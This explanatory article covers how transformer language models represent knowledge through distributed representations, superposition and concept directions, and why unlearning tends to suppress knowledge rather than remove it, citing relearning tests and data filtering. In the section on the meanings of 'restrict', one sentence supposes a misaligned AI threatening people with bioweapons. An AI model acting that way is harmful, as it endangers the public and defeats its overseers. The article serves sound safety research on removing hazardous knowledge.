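# How large models organise what they know, and why it is hard to restrict them to part of it

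## What a model's knowledge is and what it means to restrict it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until those probabilities fit the writing well. As a side effect, the model can complete sentences about chemistry, case law and basketball players. Nobody entered these facts one at a time, and the finished model contains no list of them, which makes it hard to restrict the model to part of its knowledge.

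A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and store the model's lasting knowledge. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input.

### One prompt, from start to finish

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of similar layers. The sizes given here are from a small transformer with 254 million weights that Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026).

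Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position: the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector $x$ at one position changes in layer $\ell$ like this:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

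Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention heads (32 of them in this model) and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes proportions for that position and the earlier ones, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get 4,096 numbers, puts each through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 1,024 numbers. Since layers only add to the stream, a later layer can remove something from it only by adding its opposite.

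After sixteen layers, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If training has gone well, "basketball" gets a high probability.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes roughly two stages in recalling a fact. The vector at the subject's position ("Jordan") first gathers many attributes of the subject, and attention then extracts the relevant one to the last position. At the moment of extraction, the right attribute ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject vector favoured, but first in the output of the attention step, so attention was selecting rather than merely copying. Extraction also depended on the first stage. Replacing the subject's vector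 with the one from an early layer, before the attributes had built up, cut the rate of successful extraction by up to half.

The selection is not very precise, though. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads", attention heads that attend to the name and hardly at all to what the prompt asks about it. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of these heads still extract "basketball". The answer may well be right, because other contributions can outweigh this one. But the unrequested fact has still reached the place where the answer forms, which matters for any attempt to keep a model off a topic just by asking about something else. Both papers studied short prompts about a single fact, in models that are now old, so their findings may not hold for long chains of reasoning.

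### Points, arrows and shapes

A vector of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, called activation space. If the space had only three dimensions, we could picture it as a room, with each prompt as a point in the air. Suppose French prompts are higher up than their English equivalents. The language of the prompt is then a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents and (we assume) uses. "Up" is the feature's direction, and a point's height is the feature's value. We calculate that height by taking the dot product of the point with an upward arrow of length one. The floor is a subspace, made up of every point we can reach by moving along two horizontal directions.

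Now suppose that prompts about the months of the year form a ring above the floor, with December next to January. The ring's geometry includes the distances between the months and how sharply the ring bends. Stretching the ring into a long oval changes both, but it is still one piece with one hole. Those properties are part of its topology, and only cutting or gluing can change them.

In the picture, each feature could have its own axis. Real models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

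### Why there is no row to delete

In a database, "Jordan, basketball" is a row at an address, and deleting it leaves the other rows unchanged. Researchers understood why a network has no such row decades before transformers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described two ways a network can represent things. A local representation gives each thing its own unit. A distributed representation makes each thing a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied the idea to concepts.

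Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) illustrates the difference between local and distributed representation with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input is local, with one unit for each letter in each slot. Its output is distributed, so the vowel in "we" turns the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" on and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" off, and each of these units is also used for other sounds. Smolensky's own contribution was a way to build distributed representations of structured objects such as sentences. Each role in the structure gets a vector, and so does whatever fills it. Every number in the role's vector is multiplied by every number in the filler's, and the results for all the pairs are added into a single pattern in which all the parts can share all the units.

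Each weight therefore helps to store many patterns, and one cannot point to the place where a given item is stored. Hinton and colleagues trained a toy network to map 20 letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, and after long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one of these units typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and erased none of them, whereas it would have erased one word if each unit had stored a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

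Designers can remove some of this sharing by making patterns orthogonal, so that they do not interfere with one another. But Hinton and colleagues point out that this also removes useful generalisation. When a distributed network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like them rises too, because the two patterns are similar and use the same connections. Generalisation and interference are the same mechanism, and whether its effect is welcome depends on the case.

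*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to law and policy. There is no clean way to find and delete a training example in a model's weights. One can delete a document from the training data, which are something like a database, and train a new model, but this is often prohibitively expensive for today's large models.

### Four meanings of "restrict"

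People who want to restrict a model's knowledge are after at least four different things.

1. The model does not state the knowledge. It refuses, say, or a filter catches the answer on the way out.
2. The model does not use the knowledge. Its answers are what they would be if the fact were missing, and this includes answers that never mention the fact.
3. The model cannot regain the knowledge with brief retraining.
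4. The model never had the knowledge, because nobody trained it on the relevant data.

Which of these is worth having depends on the purpose. For privacy, one relevant law is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read it as applying to models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still disputed. If this reading is right, a person can ask for a model without the influence of their data, and a model that merely declines to mention them probably wouldn't be enough.

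The worry with dangerous biology is that people will misuse what a model knows, especially if its weights are public. Refusals help little there, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them, so developers need to remove the knowledge so that retraining doesn't bring it back. Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) argues that a misaligned AI would also find it harder to threaten people with bioweapons if it knew no virology. Roger concedes that a model can still apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden end, and that it can rediscover missing knowledge or pick it up from the prompt.

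Others want narrow tools. As Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI*, a coding assistant carries a great deal of knowledge that no programmer will ever use. A smaller model with only the coding knowledge would be cheaper to run and might be safer. Hiding the other knowledge wouldn't make the model smaller, because it would still take up weights. Others want to test a model's forecasting with questions about past events, but the model may have read how those events turned out. It fails such a test if it gives the winner of an election a 95% chance because it has read the result, even if it never says who won.

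### Suppression, removal and how to tell them apart

Unlearning is the usual name for changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The word covers two outcomes, suppression and removal. Suppression hides knowledge that the weights still hold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, lists suppression methods that work on the input, on the activations inside the model and on the output scores. Removal leaves the weights holding no more of the knowledge than if it had never been in the training data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also has a grade between the two, for knowledge that is weaker in the model's representations but not entirely gone.

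It may seem odd to speak of weights "holding" a fact that has no address. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* goes as far as to call a fact in a network enacted and not stored. But a fact can leave a trace without having a location, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn that into a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, with a model trained on that world's documents. Before unlearning, the two models' weights differ in some systematic way. Removal has succeeded if, after unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure,

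$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that a model could not guess from everything else it knows.

Restricting a model's knowledge requires choosing a forget set, the data that represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, the data that represents the knowledge to keep. In the Wybitul experiment, the forget set was every biology article in English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of the training tokens. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were too close to biology to belong clearly to either set, so the experimenters measured the damage there separately. The retain set was everything else. The boundary can be harder to draw, as Bogen and colleagues show with the example of Spiderman. Leaving out only the copyrighted pictures would still leave photographs of people in Halloween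 costumes, but leaving out everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue would remove much more than intended.

A model that fails every question about the forget set after unlearning may still contain the knowledge. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, argue that tests of a model's output cannot settle whether it does, because a model that still stores an answer but doesn't output it can fail in the same way as a model that lacks the answer. The relearning test instead involves briefly retraining the altered model and measuring how fast the knowledge returns.

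Hinton and colleagues had already seen the effect behind the test in their toy network. They added random noise to its connections, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained it. Its accuracy rose much faster than it had from the same score during the original training. Words they left out of the retraining also improved, even though the pairings of word and meaning were random and unrelated. Because every weight helps to encode every word, repairing the weights for some words partly repairs them for the others.

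Deeb and Roger used the same logic in their test. They take facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, run unlearning on all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help a model date an earthquake, so if it can answer the held-out questions after retraining, those facts were still in its weights after unlearning. For facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with the unlearning methods they tried. A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because the retraining may have been poor.

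A reader of Roger's post objected that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a Harry-Potter-shaped hole, so that a little retraining would restore the whole subject even though the information really had been removed. Roger replied that if the hole can so easily be turned back into the information, there is little assurance that an attacker, or the model itself, couldn't do the same. That seems right if the aim is safety. But the test measures how hard the knowledge is to recover, and we can only infer from that whether it is gone.

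Judging whether recovery in a hundred steps is too fast requires a comparison, usually with a data-filtered model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the resulting model behaves much like a data-filtered one. It also reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after retraining on separate, harmless data, which a data-filtered model ideally would not do. The same comparison can show when unlearning has gone too far. Wybitul and colleagues stopped each unlearning run soon after the model became worse than a data-filtered model at predicting biology articles, because they considered any further decline to be damage to the model rather than removal of biology knowledge.

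Filtering the training data so that a model never had some knowledge is not the strictest of the four meanings of "restrict" in every respect. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without a certain phone number can still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. A data-filtered model may also acquire the missing knowledge quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the text from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After retraining on only 0.10 million tokens from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A second model had the same filtering, plus steps at intervals throughout training that pushed it to predict medical documents worse. It needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many. The comparison uses average error in predicting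 text, which a model can presumably reduce a lot by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers before it learns much medicine.

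## How many features fit into few dimensions

A language model's weights are far too small to store its training text word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes on disk, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, over 200 times as much. Training lowers the average prediction error over all that text, and a weight that helps predict thousands of passages lowers it more than one that records a single passage. So training favours regularities and often-repeated facts over exact wording.

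Morris and colleagues saw this in small models trained on increasing amounts of web text. As long as the text fitted in the weights, the models mostly memorised it. Their error on unseen text rose as the amount of training text approached that limit, then fell quickly once the text exceeded it. One theory they suggest is that a full model can only save space by sharing information between examples, which leads it to generalise.

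### Bits per weight

Researchers measure how much a model's weights can hold by training models on invented data whose information content they can calculate in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million fictional people and trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so these attributes contain about 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. They used the prediction error on the names and attributes alone to calculate the fewest bits a model's weights must hold to reach that accuracy. Capacity peaked at about 2 bits per weight whatever the model's depth or width, and no model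 exceeded 2.3. The data for 10 million people contains roughly 516 million bits, so by their rule of thumb (one weight for every 1.8 bits) a model with about 290 million weights should learn nearly all of these facts.

Morris and colleagues used random strings instead, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They measured memorisation as the size of the dataset in bits minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. This number rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. Their headline estimate is 3.6 bits per weight. The average over 16 model sizes is 3.51 with 16-bit weights, and doubling the precision to 32 bits raises it only to 3.83.

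The arithmetic in both papers holds up, but they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also need weights for the sentence patterns around them. Their models can also answer newly worded questions about the people, whereas a random string can only be recited. The amount of repetition differs too. About 36,000 strings would fill the largest model in Morris's table, and at his training length each would come up more than 50,000 times. Repetition matters at the low end, since Allen-Zhu and Li's figure drops to about 1 bit when each fact comes up only 100 times, but they doubt that going far beyond 1,000 would add much. Neither experiment separates the effects of these differences. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2-bit estimate as the product of quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li got it from prediction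 errors and used rounding as a separate check.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as the ends of a range, from 2 to 4 bits. That range is probably too narrow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a random-data test modelled on Morris's to another family of small transformers and got 0.78 bits, so the constant evidently depends on the set-up.

The rounding check is more relevant to removing knowledge from a model. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. Two bits of fact in an 8-bit weight is a quarter of the most it could hold, and Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the facts are packed very compactly across all the layers. The facts had no obvious compartment either, since attention layers can also store them. Models without any MLPs still reached about 2 bits per weight after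 1,000 exposures, although with 100 exposures, removing the MLPs lowered the capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

### The toy model of superposition

A limit in bits does not determine how a model arranges its features in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and is trained to recover the original values.

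The input $x$ is a list of $n$ values. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with one column per feature turns the list into a vector of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, so column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The network reads the features back with the same matrix turned on its side, adds an adjustable constant $b_i$ to each reading, and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

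$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, and counts errors on important features more heavily.

The matrix $W^\top W$ has a row and a column for every feature. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Each off-diagonal entry, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the dot product of the directions of features $i$ and $j$. This is the interference, or how much of feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$.

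Without the ReLU, a network can do no better than to represent only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU changes this by setting negative leaks to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and their directions are $+1$ and $-1$. If only one is active, the sign of $h$ shows which. If both are active, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other. At $p = 0.05$, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05.

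So sharing a dimension is worthwhile when the features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters. In the same example, a linear readout, which has no ReLU, can never account for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for knowledge in a model by training such a readout on its activations, but a poor score doesn't show that the knowledge is absent.

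Elhage and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained their networks. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. As they made the features sparser, more of them appeared, at first in opposed pairs like the one above. To see what happens when no feature is special, they gave 400 features equal importance and 30 dimensions to share. They defined the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ gets as

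$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. The fractions clustered at particular values, because the directions had settled into regular shapes: 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidiness is partly peculiar to the toy model, and it is already less tidy when the features differ. If one feature of a pentagon becomes rare enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four as two opposed pairs.

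### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles. If we accept small overlaps, it has room for vastly more. Take two random arrows of length one. Their dot product is a sum of $m$ small terms of random sign that mostly cancel, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$. The probability that it is larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $n$ random arrows there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair at all breaks the tolerance is below $n^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is no more than 1, some arrangement without a bad pair must exist, which gives us at least

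$$n = e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. With 1,024 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2 (angles between about 78° and 102°), the formula guarantees some 28,000. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to nearly 800 million.

A model may have room for many directions but be unable to use them all at once. If $k$ features are active together, their leaks can add up to as much as $k\varepsilon$. Keeping the sum small requires an $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/k$, so by the formula the number of dimensions needed grows like $k^2 \log n$. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout cannot do much better than this, whereas slower nonlinear methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector need only about $k \log (n/k)$ dimensions. Under certain assumptions about depth and weights, a network of width $m$ can compute only about $m^2/\log m$ new yes-or-no features, even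 though it could store exponentially many. Estimates of how many concepts "fit" into a model can therefore differ greatly without contradicting one another, depending on whether they count the features it can store, use at once or compute.

### Deleting one feature out of five

Suppose a network stores five features in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart, and we want to remove the first. The obvious way is to project it out by setting the component of every activation vector along that direction to zero. If the first direction points along the horizontal axis, only the vertical coordinate remains.

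| Feature | Angle | Direction before | Direction after | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 100% |
| 2 | 72° | (0.309, 0.951) | (0, 0.951) | 9.5% |
| 3 | 144° | (−0.809, 0.588) | (0, 0.588) | 65.5% |
| 4 | 216° | (−0.809, −0.588) | (0, −0.588) | 65.5% |
| 5 | 288° | (0.309, −0.951) | (0, −0.951) | 9.5% |

Features 2 and 5, the first feature's neighbours, lose about a tenth of their squared length, and features 3 and 4, on the far side, lose almost two thirds. The loss of direction is worse, because all four remaining features now lie on one line. Features 2 and 3 both point up and differ only in length, 0.951 against 0.588, and features 4 and 5 both point down in the same way. If the network now computes a height of 0.588, this could be feature 3 at full strength or feature 2 at 62% strength, and no later layer can distinguish the two from this vector.

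Two dimensions are an extreme case. When $n$ directions of length one fill $m$ dimensions evenly, projecting out any direction removes a total squared length of $n/m$ across all the features. For the pentagon this is 2.5, of which 1 was intended. For 100,000 features in 1,024 dimensions it is about 98, of which 1 was again intended, but the rest is spread over so many features that the average one loses about 0.1% of its squared length. A network that already filters out small interference may well tolerate that. The danger is greater when the overlap is uneven, because related features presumably overlap more than random ones do and would therefore lose more than the average.

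### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, but such neurons can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two features along two perpendicular axes, one neuron for each. Rotating the directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly.

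How strongly features tend to line up with neurons depends on the layer. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has little or nothing comparable, so a single coordinate is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. Even in an MLP, alignment is not guaranteed, and Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not encourage a network to confine a skill to its own set of neurons.

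They also mention incidental causes. For example, a neuron's random starting weights may make it slightly useful for two features, and training then strengthens both uses, even if the network has spare neurons.

These explanations have very different consequences for restricting a model. If a neuron is mixed only because of a rotation, one can find the right direction and remove a feature without touching the others, but no choice of axes will separate features in superposition. Showing that a model's knowledge is inseparable therefore requires evidence about the overlaps between directions, not just a count of polysemantic neurons, which people sometimes cite for this purpose.

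### Overlapping features, shared weights

Features that overlap in the activations also overlap in the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a simple example. A network must double each of two features from one layer to the next, and it stores them as opposites in one dimension. A single weight of 2 then doubles both features, so deleting it for one deletes it for the other.

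In less neat arrangements, each connection between two features mixes a useful part with an unwanted part that exists only because the directions overlap. Olah and colleagues trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both models, but the unwanted ones in one model were unrelated to those in the other. They had already seen the same pattern between two versions of a real one-layer language model. Some unwanted connections there were as strong as useful ones, so discarding the weak connections is not enough to separate the two kinds. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

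Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied how such sharing affects erased knowledge. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". In networks this small, one can read from the weights which clauses each neuron detects, and a neuron may detect more than one. The team then trained the networks to do badly on one clause until they never detected it, but the pattern of weights that encoded the clause hardly changed. After at most 60 rounds of retraining on only the other clauses, 46% of the networks again detected at least 80% of the cases of the erased clause, and the weights had moved back almost exactly along the path they took during erasure. Hinton and colleagues saw the same spontaneous recovery in their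 damaged network in 1986, but here the cause is visible in the weights. The recovery never happened when a second network was trained to imitate the first on the remaining clauses alone, which produced an entirely different set of weights.

### Superposition in real language models

Researchers know the features of a toy model because they chose them, but they have to guess those of a trained language model. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a warning that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

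Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided the problem by treating tokens as the features. The last matrix of a language model holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000 directions in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which prediction error falls as models grow. They first trained a version of the toy model with features of unequal frequency, and adjusted a penalty on the weights to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the error came from the features the network had dropped, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature and the error came from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlap between directions packed into $m$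 dimensions is about $1/m$, so the error fell in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies.

In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with 100 million to 70 billion weights, the average squared overlap between token directions did fall roughly as $1/m$. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

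The match is good, but it is limited evidence. With more tokens than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The measurement therefore shows that token directions are well spread out, but it provides little evidence about the concepts in the middle layers, which are what one would want to remove. The exponent also has other possible explanations. Liu and colleagues mention a rival theory in which many weights do the same job and their independent errors average out. This also predicts $1/m$, though they think it applies mainly to models with spare capacity. They concede that they haven't solved their toy model mathematically, that error from the processing in the layers must also play a part, and that they don't know why language models end up in strong superposition.

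If Liu and colleagues are right, performance conflicts with separability. They found that, among toy models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error, and they recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. A developer who follows that advice would get a better model for the same number of weights, but its knowledge would probably be harder to separate.

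## Concepts as directions, clusters and hierarchies

Superposition presupposes that a feature is a direction in activation space. It isn't obvious that this is true of concepts people have names for, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names an animal". The claim that it is true is the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers use the name for at least three different claims about an activation vector $x$:

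1. A linear readout can detect the concept. For some vector $w$ and constant $b$, the number $w^\top x + b$ predicts whether the concept is present. A linear probe is a readout of this kind, trained on activations that people have labelled.
2. Adding a vector changes the concept. For some vector $v$, moving from $x$ to $x + \alpha v$ makes the concept more likely in the output and leaves alone any other concept that could vary independently of it.
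3. Concepts combine by addition. The activation is a sum $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. The weakest claim is that a probe can separate the examples of a concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe may do this well even when there is no consistent direction for manipulating the concept.

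Even when a concept has both a direction for reading it and a direction for changing it, the two can differ. Suppose one concept's readout is $(1, 0)$ and another's is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation raises both readings by 1. To raise only the first, we must add $(1, -1)$ instead.

### From word pairs to angles

The hypothesis is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) argued that the step from the word vector for "man" to the one for "woman" points in the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen". People usually quote this as king − man + woman = queen.

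The equation is only approximate. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such parallelograms in an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, using pairs such as countries and their capitals. The steps were far from parallel, partly because the largest differences between the words' activations reflected word length. The pairs lined up much better after the team projected the activations onto the directions that best separated the relations. Some improvement was to be expected, because the projection is chosen to bring pairs already known to share a relation close together.

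Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the different claims fit together at the very end of a model, where the final vector $h$ meets the vocabulary. The score of a token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with that token's own vector $\gamma_y$, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h^\top(\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

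If the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", we can use a single direction to read the gender of the next word in both cases. An analogy among token vectors therefore gives us a probe that we don't have to train.

They tested this on LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb forms, plurals and translations. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked whether the one left out pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up with that direction much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

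To say that two concepts are similar or independent, one also needs the angle between their directions, and training does not determine it. We can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final vector by the inverse of $A$'s transpose, and all the scores, and so all the predictions, stay the same. But $A$ can turn two perpendicular directions into nearly parallel ones. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose the angles by a rule, namely that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. They assumed that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its readings for two such concepts are uncorrelated. This led them to replace the ordinary dot product of two directions $u$ and $v$ with

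$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. They call this the causal inner product. Using it amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching and squeezing it until the cloud of token vectors is equally wide in every direction. The formula is not the only one that fits their rule. The rule leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and they say they have no principle for setting them.

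The same matrix turns the direction used to read a concept into the direction that changes it. Given the prompt "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next word is "king". As the experimenters added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The second form of the hypothesis requires that this vector leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, and it did.

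### A category and its members

"Animal" has no opposite word to pair it with. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to such categories. Suppose that adding a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ makes animal words likelier. It should not also make "dog" likelier relative to "cat", because then it would be partly a dog vector. With $g$ for the whitened token vectors, this means

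$$\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top (g_{\text{dog}} - g_{\text{cat}}) = 0$$

So every animal word must have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and his co-authors then scale each category's vector so that its squared length equals the dot product its members share, and prove several relations. For a category $w$ with subcategories $z_0$ and $z_1$,

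$$\ell_w \perp (\ell_{z_1} - \ell_w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_w \perp (\ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0})$$

In words, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", and so is the difference between "mammal" and "bird".

For example, suppose a tiny vocabulary has only four animal words, dog, cat, eagle and parrot, and their vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The vector of a category is then the average of its words' vectors.

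| Concept | Vector | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | ¼ |
| mammal | (½, ½, 0, 0) | ½ |
| bird | (0, 0, ½, ½) | ½ |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The dot product of "animal" and "mammal" is ¼, which is also the squared length of "animal", so the step from one to the other is perpendicular to "animal". The vector for "dog" is the sum of the vector for "animal", the step from "animal" to "mammal" and the step from "mammal" to "dog". These three vectors are perpendicular to one another, and their squared lengths, ¼, ¼ and ½, add up to 1.

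The kinds within a category form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for three kinds or a tetrahedron for four. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports these shapes for related languages in several open models. The shape for the Germanic languages is roughly perpendicular to the direction for "Germanic", and more similar languages lie closer together.

For a larger test, Park and his co-authors took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. In Gemma-2B, an earlier Google model, the noun categories behaved as predicted. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, the held-out words averaged close to 1 along their category's vector, and random words averaged close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled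 the token vectors among the words.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the geometry is nevertheless trivial. They found the same right angles and shapes for categories of random, unrelated objects, and also when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. This can happen because nothing in the table above depends on what the words mean. If we put dog and eagle in one invented category and cat and parrot in another, all the relations still hold exactly. Golechha and colleagues give a similar example with six letters, but they use the sum of the members where Park's scaling requires the average. The first relation therefore fails in their version, though this is easy to fix. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular, but that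 is enough dimensions to make most of them nearly perpendicular.

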